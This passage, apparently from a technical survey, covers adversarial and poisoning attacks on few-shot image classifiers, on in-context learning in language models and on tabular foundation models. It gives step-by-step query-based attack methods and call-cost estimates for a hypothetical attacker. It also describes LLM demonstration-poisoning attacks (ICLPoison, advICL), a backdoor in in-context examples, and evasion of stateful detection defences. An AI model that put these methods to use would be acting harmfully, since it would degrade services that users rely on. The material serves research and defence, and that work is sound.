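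Another variant assumes that the attacker alters only a few examples, each only slightly. It adds random noise to the images, which limits how far small pixel changes can move an embedding, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model to reduce the loss of accuracy. With seven altered examples on tiered-ImageNet, it certified 48% of test images, while the methods it was compared with certified none.

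None of these guarantees covers changes to the query image, so a classifier with a certified support set can still misclassify a perturbed photograph. If the attacker supplies the whole support set, as in the backdoor attack of Liu and colleagues, trimming can't help because there are no clean examples to keep.

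## Attacks built from the model's answers

An attacker whose perturbations don't transfer can still use the target model's answers to build an attack. They submit an image, read the answer, change the image and submit it again. Whether this is practical depends largely on how many model calls it takes. These attacks are score-based if the answers contain probabilities or other scores, and decision-based if they contain only labels. The attacker can estimate the gradient from scores, change the image at random and keep the changes that help, or trace the boundary between two classes from labels alone.

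### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can read scores can measure the gradient that PGD would otherwise compute from the target's weights. *Zeroth order optimization* (ZOO), an attack from 2017 that *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes, raises one pixel value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

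where eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. This takes two calls per pixel value.

A cheaper estimator changes all the pixels at once in a random direction, as *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) explains before adapting the idea to text. With q random directions uₖ, whose entries have mean zero and variance one, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/q) Σₖ uₖ · [L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ)] / 2σ.

The fraction measures how fast the loss changes along one direction, and multiplying it by uₖ assigns that change to every pixel. Most of these assignments are wrong, but the errors cancel out on average. *Towards High Transferability on Neural Network for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Zhai, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses this paired version and calls it natural evolution strategies (NES).

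In the toy classifier, the margin's slopes with respect to the three pixels are (4, −6, −2). Along the direction (1, 1, 1), the margin changes at a rate of −4, which contributes (−4, −4, −4) to the gradient estimate. Along (1, −1, 1), it changes at a rate of 8, which contributes (8, −8, 8). The average of the two contributions is (2, −6, 2), which has the right signs at the first two pixels and the wrong sign at the third. The attacker would therefore take the step ε(−1, +1, −1), which still flips the label but needs a larger ε than the step based on the exact gradient. If the attacker also measures the directions (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1), the average over all four is exactly (4, −6, −2).

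### The cost on a few-shot classifier

An 84-by-84 colour image has 21,168 pixel values, so an exact two-sided gradient takes 42,336 calls. PGD needs a new gradient in every round, so a 20-round attack on one query image takes 846,720 calls. With the marketplace seller's 10,000 calls a month, a single gradient would take more than four months.

Support poisoning requires far more computation. The 25 images of a 5-way 5-shot support set have 529,200 pixel values, so an exact gradient requires 1,058,400 altered support sets, two for each value. The target must adapt to each set, and the attacker must then measure the new classifier's loss on query images. With 75 query images, or 15 per class, one gradient takes about 79 million predictions.

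Random directions reduce these numbers because the attacker doesn't need every sign. As with transferred perturbations, the right signs on 56% of the slope can be enough against a fragile target. If all d slopes are equally large, an estimate from q directions has the right sign for a fraction of roughly Φ(√(q/d)) of the pixel values, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table uses this formula to give the number of queries needed to get 56% of the signs right.

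| What the attacker perturbs | Pixel values | Exact gradient | 56% of signs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query image | 21,168 | 42,336 calls | about 1,050 calls |
| One support image | 21,168 | 42,336 re-adaptations | about 1,050 re-adaptations |
| All 25 support images | 529,200 | 1,058,400 re-adaptations | about 26,200 re-adaptations |

In practice, attackers use much rougher estimates and take more steps. *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning* (Fu, Sun and Wang, 2022, a different group from the Fu and colleagues who identified hidden encoders) used only 14 directions per step on CIFAR-10 images. Those images have 3,072 pixel values, so by the same formula a single estimate would get about 53% of the signs right. But over successive steps the errors partly cancel, while the correct part adds up. The paper used a one-sided version of the estimator, which takes 15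 calls per step, so its limit of 600 calls allowed 40 steps. Without surrogates, this estimator gave images a chosen wrong label 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the target, in an average of 203 to 272 calls.

There is evidence from ordinary training that an attacker can poison a model using only its outputs. In an experiment in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020), the attacker altered 15% of a model's training samples. An attack that estimated gradients from the model's outputs reduced test accuracy about as much as one that computed them with full access to the model. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) analyses how many evaluations such methods need to converge. Neither paper deals with few-shot adaptation. The marketplace seller could run such an attack through their own account, but a free account's 20 training iterations would be too few to estimate even one rough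 gradient for a single support image.

### Random search

The Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. At each step, it picks a random square region of the image and shifts the colours inside it to the limits of the ε box. It keeps the change if the target's scores move in the attacker's favour and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink as the attack goes on.

The toy classifier's input has three pixels, so each "square" is one pixel. With ε = 0.42 and a starting margin of 5, raising the third pixel lowers the margin to 4.16, so the attacker keeps that change. Raising the first pixel would increase the margin to 5.84, so the attacker lowers it instead, which reduces the margin to 2.48. Raising the second pixel reduces the margin to −0.04, and the label changes to B. The attacker has found the same perturbation as the white-box attack without calculating any slopes.

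Random search often needs fewer calls than gradient estimation. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the Square Attack, which uses random search, and NES, which estimates gradients, with a limit of 10,000 calls per image. On four CIFAR-10 classifiers, with ε at about 8/255 and any wrong label counting as success, the Square Attack always succeeded and took an average of 166 to 342 calls, while NES averaged 285 to 823. The difference was larger on four ImageNet classifiers when the attacker wanted a particular label. The Square Attack succeeded on at least 99% of images, and NES on 33% to 79%.

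At the rates for CIFAR-10, which has a comparable number of classes, the marketplace seller could attack between 29 and 60 photographs a month, up from the four estimated from the test by Suya and colleagues. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) even reports that the Square Attack needs only a few dozen calls. Yin and colleagues found similar medians on ImageNet, between 26 and 68 calls, for attacks that accept any wrong label. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as a success. An attack on a classifier with five very different classes has fewer easy mistakes to exploit.

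Random search is also useful to defenders, because it can succeed where misleading gradients make PGD fail. On some hardened classifiers of handwritten digits, *Square Attack* (2019) reports lower accuracy under random search than under the best white-box attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that AutoAttack therefore runs the Square Attack, with up to 5,000 calls to the model, alongside three attacks that use gradients.

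### Following the boundary from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from small changes to an ordinary image, because the label stays the same. Most label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the target model already misclassifies and move it towards the original. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced one of the best-known of these methods, and *Back in Black* (2021) describes it step by step.

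1. Add noise to the original image until the target gives a wrong label.
2. Search along the line between the noisy image and the original, halving the interval with each call, to find a point on the boundary.
3. Make many small random changes at that point and record the labels. Average the changes, reversing those that kept the original label. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
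4. Take a step in that direction and return to step 2.

Suppose the toy attacker's noisy version of the image (1, 0.5, 0.5) is (0.4, 1, 1), which gets the label B. The line between the two images crosses the boundary near (0.53, 0.89, 0.89). From there, a small change in the direction (1, 1, 1) gives B, (1, −1, 1) gives A, and (−1, 1, 1) gives B. Reversing the direction that gives A and averaging all three gives (−1, 3, 1)/3, which has the same signs as the best attack step.

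*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) turns the labels into a continuous measurement. The attacker measures how far the image can move in a given direction before its label changes, then looks for the direction with the shortest distance. In the toy case, moving every pixel equally along (−1, +1, +1) reaches the boundary at 0.417, and along (−1, +1, −1) at 0.625. The attacker can reuse the random-direction method to estimate how this distance varies with direction. Each measurement takes several calls because the attacker has to search for the boundary.

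In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) consider most label-only methods impractical because they need too many calls to the model, and use surrogates to reduce the number. Labels would be an especially poor guide for support poisoning, because a small change to the support set will usually leave the labels of all 75 query images unchanged. With 75 images, accuracy can change only in steps of 1.3 percentage points.

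### What a returned embedding adds

If the service returns embeddings, the attacker can use the two calls along a direction u to measure how each number in the embedding changes, and then calculate the slope along u of any loss that depends on the embedding. In the toy case, the embedding changes at the rate (2, 2) along u = (1, 1, 1). The margin's slope with respect to the embedding is (4, −6), so its slope along u is 4 · 2 − 6 · 2 = −4, the same value obtained from the scores.

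For one query image and one task, an embedding therefore doesn't reduce the number of directions needed, although it helps a great deal compared with a label. Again, the attacker can reuse an embedding for other tasks, which is its advantage over a score. If a later task has prototypes at (0, 1) for A and (3, 1) for B, the margin's slope with respect to the embedding is (−6, 0). The attacker can then calculate that its slope along u is −12 without another call.

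Access to embeddings eliminates more model calls in support poisoning, if the encoder is frozen and the attacker knows the adaptation rule. The attacker embeds the 75 query images once, estimates how each support image's embedding responds to its pixels, and averages the support embeddings into prototypes locally. At the rough accuracy in the table, this takes about 26,200 calls for all 25 support images. With scores alone, the attacker would need the same number of re-adaptations and almost two million predictions. The reduction would be smaller for MAML or CNAPs, because changing one support image also changes how the encoder processes the others.

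### Searching in fewer dimensions

An attacker can also save calls by setting fewer values, because the number of directions needed grows with the number of values. If every 4-by-4 block of an 84-by-84 image shares one change per colour, 1,323 values remain, and an exact gradient takes 2,646 calls. However, the best perturbation made of such blocks is weaker than the best one overall.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* learns the smaller space from a surrogate. Its method, TREMBA, trains a network that compresses an image into a short code and decodes the code into a perturbation that fools the surrogate. To attack the target, TREMBA adjusts the code and leaves the decoder unchanged. The code is the "embedding" in the title; it describes a perturbation and is unrelated to the output of a few-shot encoder. The search works well if some of the perturbations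 that fool the surrogate also fool the target.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reduces the search even further. The attack computes each perturbation on several surrogates at once and uses the target's answers only to adjust each surrogate's weight. On ImageNet classifiers, it produced the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time with about three calls per image. On Google's commercial Cloud Vision service, it produced an error 91% of the time, averaging 2.9 calls. With so few calls, the attack relies mostly on transfer. In the ImageNet tests, the surrogates had learned the same categories as the targets.

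### Call-based attacks on few-shot classifiers

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that reports results for a score-based or label-based attack on its own against a few-shot classifier. The usual test is white-box. For example, *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) measures robustness with 20 rounds of PGD on 1,000 tasks per setting. Tan et al. and Xu et al. also used white-box access when they poisoned support sets.

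Dong and colleagues tested their hardened few-shot classifiers with AutoAttack, which probably included the Square Attack. However, AutoAttack reports the worst result over four attacks, so a success could come from any of them. Publishing the Square Attack's result separately would be easy and would show how much an attacker could achieve with 5,000 scores and no gradients.

The closest published tests use other classifiers built on large pre-trained encoders. *CLIPure* (2025) proposes protecting CLIP's zero-shot classification by cleaning image embeddings before comparing them with the class names. Under the Square Attack at ε = 8/255, one version of the defence had only 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 10% expected from guessing. Another version remained effective against black-box attacks.

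*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) tests a design closer to few-shot learning, in which the user freezes a vision transformer and trains only a small number of additional parameters. The table gives accuracy under the label-only attack RayS and under perturbations transferred from an ensemble of surrogates. The first two rows are existing adversarial training methods, and ADAPT is the paper's own.

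| Training method | Label-only attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 5.06% | 66.55% |
| TRADES | 11.71% | 66.27% |
| ADAPT | 43.05% | 58.21% |

The paper suggests that the first two methods trained on gradients from the original frozen network, so they learned to resist perturbations built from such gradients but not others. The transfer attack also used gradients from ordinary pre-trained networks, while RayS used no gradients. A few-shot defence tested only against PGD and transferred perturbations might therefore be just as weak against an attacker who queries the model enough times.

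Estimating gradients by querying the model already works in few-shot learning for a harmless purpose. *Black-Box Tuning of Vision-Language Models with Effective Gradient Approximation* (2023) adapts a CLIP model to new classes without access to its weights. By default, it uses 256 queries per gradient estimate, and the gradients are for the parameters of a short prompt, not for pixels. Adding this tuning to an existing adapter raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from 74.0% to 75.1%.

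### Attackers who use meta-learning

Papers with "meta-learning" and "attack" in their titles cover two separate topics. Some are about attacks on meta-learners, and others are about attacks that use meta-learning to query an ordinary classifier fewer times. Xu and colleagues' MetaAttacker, for example, poisons few-shot learners, while the similarly named Meta Attack, which Du and colleagues published in 2020, trains a network to predict the gradients of ordinary classifiers.

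The Meta Attack trains a network on the gradients of many known models. During an attack, it occasionally queries the target to measure part of its gradient, adjusts the network to match, and uses the network's predictions between measurements. Zhai and colleagues do much the same with NES estimates. On CIFAR-10, they make a real estimate every fourth round, so an 80-round attack needs 20 estimates instead of 80. On handwritten digits, they make one every eighth round.

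*Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query Efficient Black Box Attacks* (2021) trains a model, called the Simulator, to imitate the target's answers rather than its gradients. This training happens before the attack and uses only other models. In the first rounds of an attack, the attacker queries the target and uses its answers to tune the Simulator. The attacker can then send many of the later queries to the Simulator instead.

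Fu, Sun and Wang use meta-learning to train one starting perturbation on four surrogates, so that a few further steps will adapt it to almost any image. They then refine it on the target with the random-direction estimator. On one CIFAR-10 target, VGG13, this raised the rate of reaching the chosen label from 85.11% to 96.33% and cut the average number of calls from 271 to 130. Across five targets, the success rate ranged from 96.33% to 99.67%. A random starting perturbation of the same size helped much less.

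They also trained the perturbation on pictures of animals and applied it to pictures of vehicles, where it still succeeded on at least 95% of images. But in both tests the target label was one of the surrogates' own ten classes, so the second test changed only the images. The perturbations were fairly large, with a typical ℓ2 norm of about 3. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would change each pixel value by about 14/255.

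Yin and colleagues treat each image they attack as a separate task. They use meta-learning on a surrogate model to train a perturbation generator that can adapt to new images in a few steps. During the attack, they tune the surrogate with the target's answers, tune the generator with the surrogate, and use the generator's output as the starting point for an ordinary attack. They also reran several older methods. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the average number of calls in successful attacks, as ranges over four targets. The perturbation limit on ImageNet was ε = 0.05, or about 13/255.

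| Attack | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | ImageNet, any wrong label | ImageNet, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack | 99.8–100%, 602–759 | 87.4–95.4%, 2,635–3,824 | 10.3–33.8%, 7,177–8,408 |
| TREMBA | not in the main comparison | 96.9–100%, 160–1,233 | 13.3–91.1%, 2,494–9,462 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 166–342 | 99.4–100%, 73–211 | 99.0–100%, 1,098–1,789 |
| Generator, then Square Attack | 100%, 30–58 | 100%, 25–124 | 99.7–100%, 784–1,455 |

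The Meta Attack, which learns to predict gradients, needed more calls than plain random search in every setting. TREMBA's results depended heavily on the target network. It reached the chosen label on 91.1% of images for one network and 13.3% for another.

The generator saved calls mainly through transfer. On CIFAR-10, the median untargeted attack took one call, so the generator's first proposal fooled the target on more than half of the images. The generator helped less on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, to which perturbations transfer less easily. It lowered the Square Attack's average from 941 to 865 calls on one of these networks and from 871 to 725 on another.

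### What changes when the target is a few-shot classifier

Most of these attackers assume the surrogate and the target have the same labels. Fu, Sun and Wang train a separate perturbation for each wanted label, and an attacker who uses a Simulator to imitate scores must know which classes the scores are for. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *DifAttack* that methods that use surrogate gradients during the attack work less well when the label sets differ, because the attacker may have no corresponding class from which to compute the gradient. A few-shot target's classes aren't defined until its user supplies the support set.

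An attacker who knows the class names can partly solve this by collecting examples and building prototypes on the surrogate. DifAttack avoids the problem by training a network to separate the features that make an image adversarial from those that determine how it looks. It then searches over the adversarial features using only the target's answers.

Yin and colleagues directly tested a change of labels by training surrogates on CIFAR-10 and targets on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The generator still reduced the Square Attack's average number of calls, but only by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, compared with 5.5 to 5.9 when both models were trained on CIFAR-10. Their published loss for tuning the surrogate compares its outputs with the target's class by class, so it can't be applied as written when the surrogate has ten outputs and the target has a hundred. They don't explain in the main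 text what they did instead.

They also attacked Imagga, a commercial photo-tagging service whose training data are unknown. They allowed 500 calls for each of 100 ImageNet photographs and counted an attack as successful if it removed the original top three labels. With the generator, the Square Attack's success rate rose from 49% to 69%, and its average number of calls fell from 51 to 14. This is encouraging for the marketplace seller, who also faces a private encoder, although Imagga has a fixed list of more than 3,000 labels.

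Another assumption is that the target stays the same while the attacker learns about it. A few-shot classifier changes whenever its user replaces the support set, even if the encoder stays the same. The attacker's knowledge of the encoder should remain useful, but a surrogate tuned to imitate the old scores may mislead the attacker about the new task. In support poisoning, every call that tests a new poison also creates a new classifier.

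An attacker could train for these conditions by meta-learning on few-shot tasks, each with new classes and prototypes. Hu and colleagues already do this with their proxy tasks for universal perturbations. In the papers by Yin and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues, though, a task is an image to attack or an ordinary classifier, so the attacker never trains on a classifier that learns from a support set.

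### Defences against repeated calls

Some defences make the scores less informative. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying the raw scores by a random factor, which leaves the top label unchanged. In the toy case, raising the first pixel by 0.1 increases the margin from 5 to 5.4. If the random factors for the two calls are 0.9 and 1.1, the attacker sees margins of 4.5 and 5.94 and calculates a slope of 14.4 instead of 4. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reshapes the gradient information in the scores without using randomness. It reports lower success rates for all four attacks tested and no loss of accuracy on clean inputs, but predictions take about 15% longer. Defences that leave the labels unchanged don't stop label-only attacks, though those attacks already need more calls than score-based ones.

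A service can also disturb the input. Yin and colleagues attacked a wide ImageNet network with and without two such defences. Adding small random noise to each image reduced the Square Attack's success rate only from 100% to 88.9%, but raised the average number of calls it needed from 136 to 1,488. JPEG compression cut the success rate of NES from 96.5% to 13.2%, but barely affected the Square Attack, which still succeeded every time with an average of 141 calls. A defence that stops gradient estimation may do nothing against random search.

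Other defences, called *stateful* because they keep a record of past calls, look for the many nearly identical images that an attacker usually submits. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes two. One turns images into embeddings and looks for similar ones from the same account. The other, Blacklight, computes short fingerprints from overlapping parts of each image and compares them with a database covering all users. Both can raise false alarms when a harmless user submits similar images, such as stills from a security camera.

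Newer systems look for other patterns. GWAD examines how the images change from one call to the next, while QPA links similar images into a graph and looks for suspicious groups. AdvQDet compares embeddings from a version of CLIP trained to recognise attacked copies of an image, and its designers say it usually detects an attack within three calls. The papers on all three report a success rate of 0% for a strong earlier attack designed to adapt to such defences. Ali, Azad and colleagues dispute the wider claim that these systems are completely robust in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They found that all three remain vulnerable to other attacks, though random changes to the input make AdvQDet harder to defeat.

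False alarms would be a particular problem for few-shot classifiers that distinguish between similar classes. Ali and colleagues measured how often AdvQDet mistook a traffic sign for an attacked copy of a sign from another class. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, this happened with 90.69% of the images of one speed-limit sign and 16.41% of stop signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced the rates to 31.84% and 0.50%. AdvQDet answers a suspicious call with the stored prediction for the earlier image it matched, so an honest user could receive the wrong label.

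Stateful defences are designed to detect a search in progress, so they don't address perturbations made entirely on a surrogate. The tests by Ali and colleagues also involved only images submitted for classification. Customers of a few-shot service upload support sets too, and an honest customer may well retrain the same classifier several times with nearly the same photographs.

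## Language and tabular models that learn from examples in the input

Large language models can learn a classification task without anyone building a classifier. If a user writes out three film reviews, labels each "positive" or "negative", and adds a fourth review without a label, the model's most likely next word is usually a label for the fourth. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The labelled reviews act as the support set and the unlabelled one as the query. With f for the model, the prediction is

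ŷ = f([x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x_query]).

In-context learning does not change the model's weights or use a separate head. The "classifier" exists only while the model processes the input containing the examples. Each example can affect how the model processes the other examples and the query, so in-context learning resembles CNAPs more than a prototypical network.

### Hidden weights and limits on text

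Commercial language models usually allow only black-box access. The provider keeps the weights, and customers send and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of the next words. Someone who poisons the examples may have even less access. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, consider an attacker who can alter part of a dataset from which other people later draw their examples. This attacker doesn't know which model those people use, how many examples they include, how they format them or what they want to classify.

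Text has no direct equivalent of ε, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 8/255. He and colleagues allow at most five edits per example, counted in words, characters or added tokens (the short pieces into which a model splits text). *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate network to embed each example before and after the change, and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the two embeddings. Both limits are looser than they look, because five replacements change a quarter of a 20-word sentence, and two sentences with similar embeddings can still differ in ways a reader would notice.

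### A feature attack on the examples

ICLPoison, by He and colleagues, is a feature attack in the second sense, since it disturbs a surrogate's inner layers. It uses the *hidden state*, the vector that each layer computes for the last token of the input, because earlier research found that these vectors encode the task the model has picked up from the examples. The version that replaces words works as follows.

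1. Put one example and a stand-in query into the surrogate, and record the hidden state at every layer.
2. Delete each word of the example in turn, and select the five words whose removal changes the hidden states most.
3. For each selected word, try a list of synonyms and keep the one that changes the hidden states most.
4. Leave the label as it was, and repeat for the next example.

If h_l and h′_l are the hidden states at layer l before and after the edits, the attack maximises

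min over l of ‖ h_l/‖h_l‖ − h′_l/‖h′_l‖ ‖.

The minimum forces the edits to disturb every layer. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only the angle between them, so this is the untargeted cosine objective from the image attacks, applied to all layers at once. The attack edits each example separately, so it can't rely on particular clean examples the way the joint attack on image support sets probably does.

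The table shows results for inputs with five examples from SST2, a set of film-review sentences with two labels. The surrogate is Llama2-7B, and the attacker has edited all the examples. The models date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures are not a guide to current products.

| Target | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms chosen on the target | Synonyms chosen on Llama2-7B |
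|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | same model |
| Pythia-2.8B | 76.5% | 70.2% | 17.5% | 38.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.8% | 79.4% | 19.4% | 39.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 83.8% | 83.1% | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 85.4% | 82.8% | 14.8% | 31.7% |
| MPT-7B | 89.0% | 82.9% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8% | 89.7% | not possible | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | not possible | 81.5% |

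On the five other open models, the transferred edits caused 64% to 86% of the accuracy loss caused by edits chosen on the target itself. On GPT-4, they lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across five datasets, compared with 4.2 for random labels. He and colleagues suggest that models smaller than the surrogate are more vulnerable, but the smallest model in the table, Pythia-2.8B, lost the fewest points of the five.

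Most of the open models scored below 40%, even though guessing gives 50% on a two-label task and nothing in the objective pushes the model towards the wrong label. He and colleagues let each model generate its answer freely, so the poisoned examples may have led the models to produce text that was neither label, which would presumably count as an error. A few-shot image classifier can't fail this way, because its head always picks one of the N classes.

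These results may not apply to images for other reasons as well. Replacing a word can change a sentence's meaning, which makes the sentence a worse example for any model, even if no surrogate was used to choose the word. A pixel change within 8/255 has no meaning that all encoders share. Comparing the chosen edits with five random synonym replacements would show how much of the damage depends on the hidden states, but the paper compares them only with clean text and random labels. Language models also learn from overlapping collections of web text, which may make their hidden states respond to the same words. Shared data can't be enough for the attack to transfer, though, since Oldewage and colleagues tested two image encoders with identical training data and the poison still mostly failed when half the support set was clean.

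The share of poisoned examples matters most for this comparison. Image poison also transferred well when the attacker controlled every example. He et al. tested partial poisoning only on the surrogate. Editing 10% of the dataset lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST2 by over 7%, and editing 20% lowered it by 15%. With five random examples per input, a 10% share puts at least one edited example into 41% of inputs. These results don't show whether one edited example among four clean ones would also harm a different model.

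On the same model, changing the format or number of examples had little effect on the synonym attack. Accuracy under attack was 17.9% to 18.5% across three formats, and 14.3% to 19.3% with three, five or seven examples. Rewriting the poisoned examples with GPT-4 raised accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% when the attacker had added meaningless tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% when the attacker had swapped synonyms.

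### Editing examples with the model's scores

Wang and colleagues used no surrogate. Their score-based attack, advICL, uses the target's scores for each label and keeps the edits that lower the correct label's score. The edits insert, delete or swap characters, or swap words. They change only the examples, which serve as the support set.

With eight examples, the attack cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 77.8% to 1.8% on DBpedia, which has 14 topics, and from 92.2% to 40.2% on SST-2 (the same film reviews). With one example, accuracy on DBpedia fell less, from 71.0% to 28.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that more examples make in-context learning less robust. However, their attacker may edit every example, so eight examples also allow about eight times as many edits. The attack also uses the query text and its correct label, which someone poisoning a shared dataset wouldn't have.

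A second version optimises the same edited examples against 15 queries in turn. The table gives LLaMA-7B's accuracy on queries the attacker had not used, again with eight examples. TREC contains questions sorted by type, and in RTE the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Clean | Edits made for one query | Edits made for 15 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 78.6% | 52.7% | 21.7% |
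| SST-2 | 93.7% | 71.4% | 55.3% |
| TREC | 59.4% | 54.3% | 29.7% |
| RTE | 63.9% | 65.3% | 57.7% |

SST-2 and RTE each have two labels, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The stronger attack left the model only slightly more accurate than that on both. Wang and colleagues call these attacks transferable, meaning that they work on new queries to the same model. As with poisoned images, this is poor evidence that they would work on another model.

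Attackers can plant backdoors in text examples too. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ICLAttack, which hides a trigger in the examples or the surrounding text without changing the model's weights.

### The same training recipe with a different random seed

With small models, researchers can test transfer while holding the architecture and training data fixed. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a number from examples of a linear rule. The attacker alters some examples to make the model output a chosen number.

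They prove that for a transformer with a single linear layer, altering one example is enough. Such a network effectively takes one step of gradient descent on the examples. If the inputs are single numbers and there are M examples, its prediction has the form

ŷ = w · x_query · (1/M) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ,

where training fixes w. Suppose w = 0.4 and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x. For x_query = 1, the prediction is 0.4 · (2 + 8)/2 = 2, which is correct. An attacker who wants the answer 10 only has to change the first label from 2 to 42, because 0.4 · (42 + 8)/2 = 10. Nothing in the formula discards an outlier.

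Attacking larger transformers required a gradient-based search. Changing the input values of one example was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's chosen number, while changing only labels took several examples. Anwar and colleagues call changing the input values a "feature-attack", which adds a fourth meaning to the term. Longer inputs made the attacks less effective when the number of altered examples stayed fixed, but not when their proportion stayed fixed.

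The attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers that differed only in their random starting weights. Transfer worsened as the networks got deeper, even though the networks predicted clean examples about equally well. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the deeper networks had learned different ways of learning from examples.

Gupta and colleagues found that pixel perturbations transfer easily between image classifiers with different random starts. The results are compatible, since poisoned examples have to pass through a learning step, unlike those perturbations. Anwar and colleagues also used a strict test, which required the second model to output the attacker's chosen number. When they moved attacks from the one-layer network to deeper ones, the predictions became much less accurate but did not reach that number. Poisoned examples may therefore make a second model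 inaccurate more easily than they make it produce a chosen output.

### Tables as context

Tabular foundation models apply in-context learning to spreadsheets. Developers train them mostly on synthetic tables, and the user then supplies labelled rows and a row to classify. There are often thousands of labelled rows, so these models use the same mechanism as few-shot learning but with many more examples.

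Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked the query row and left the labelled rows unchanged. Their perturbations had to stay within a distance limit and obey the rules of each dataset, such as that a salary can't be negative. They ran a version of PGD that corrects rule violations after each step, followed by a genetic search. The table gives the percentage of positive-class rows that two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, still classified correctly on data about loans and phishing links. VIME and RLN are neural networks trained on each dataset in the ordinary way, and XGBoost uses decision trees.

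| Perturbation made on | Loans, TabPFNv2 | Loans, TabICL | Links, TabPFNv2 | Links, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 59.6% | 59.6% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.2% | 22.7% | 25.4% | 67.2% |
| TabICL | 26.0% | 10.1% | 67.9% | 20.3% |
| VIME | 9.9% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 69.1% |
| RLN | 19.9% | 22.6% | 63.0% | 17.5% |
| XGBoost | 28.8% | 29.7% | 62.5% | 63.5% |

The surrogate most similar to the target did not always produce the most effective perturbations. On the loan data, perturbations made on VIME worked about as well as direct attacks on either foundation model, but on the link data they hardly affected TabPFNv2. On the link data, RLN's perturbations did slightly more damage to TabICL than the direct attack did, so the direct attack had not found the most damaging perturbation.

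Djilani and colleagues also gave the attacker the same foundation model as the target but different labelled rows. On hospital data, a tenth of the target's rows worked nearly as well as all of them, and on loan data, other records worked better than the target's own. On the links, however, having the exact rows helped. The hospital and loan results support the idea that an attacker with a public encoder can often manage with substitute support images, although substitutes for thousands of rows are probably closer to the originals than substitutes for five photographs.

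### One wrong label and no surrogate

Corrupting the labelled rows has little effect on average accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), an attack called hub poisoning lowered TabPFN's average score over 49 datasets from 0.854 to 0.828. XGBoost's score fell further, from 0.828 to 0.782.

An attacker who cares about one prediction can do much better. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced a random labelled row with a mislabelled copy of the row to be classified. This requires no gradients, surrogate or model calls, but the attacker must know in advance which row will be classified. On 30 two-class datasets with up to 2,400 labelled rows each, one copy reversed an average of 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Predictions for other rows barely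 changed, so a check of overall performance would miss the attack.

As a control, Alparslan inserted the same copies with the correct label, which reversed only one correct prediction across all models and datasets, so the wrong label causes the effect. Ordinary models trained on the poisoned rows were also vulnerable. One mislabeled copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions by a random forest (a collection of decision trees), but 1.8% of those by a logistic regression.

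The two foundation models fail in different ways. In TabICL, the copy turns the query row's embedding towards the mean of the wrong class, while the class means barely move. TabPFN takes a weighted vote of the labelled rows. Where one copy reversed the prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average, which was not enough to decide the vote alone. But it also raised the weight of the wrong class's genuine rows from 11% to 45%.

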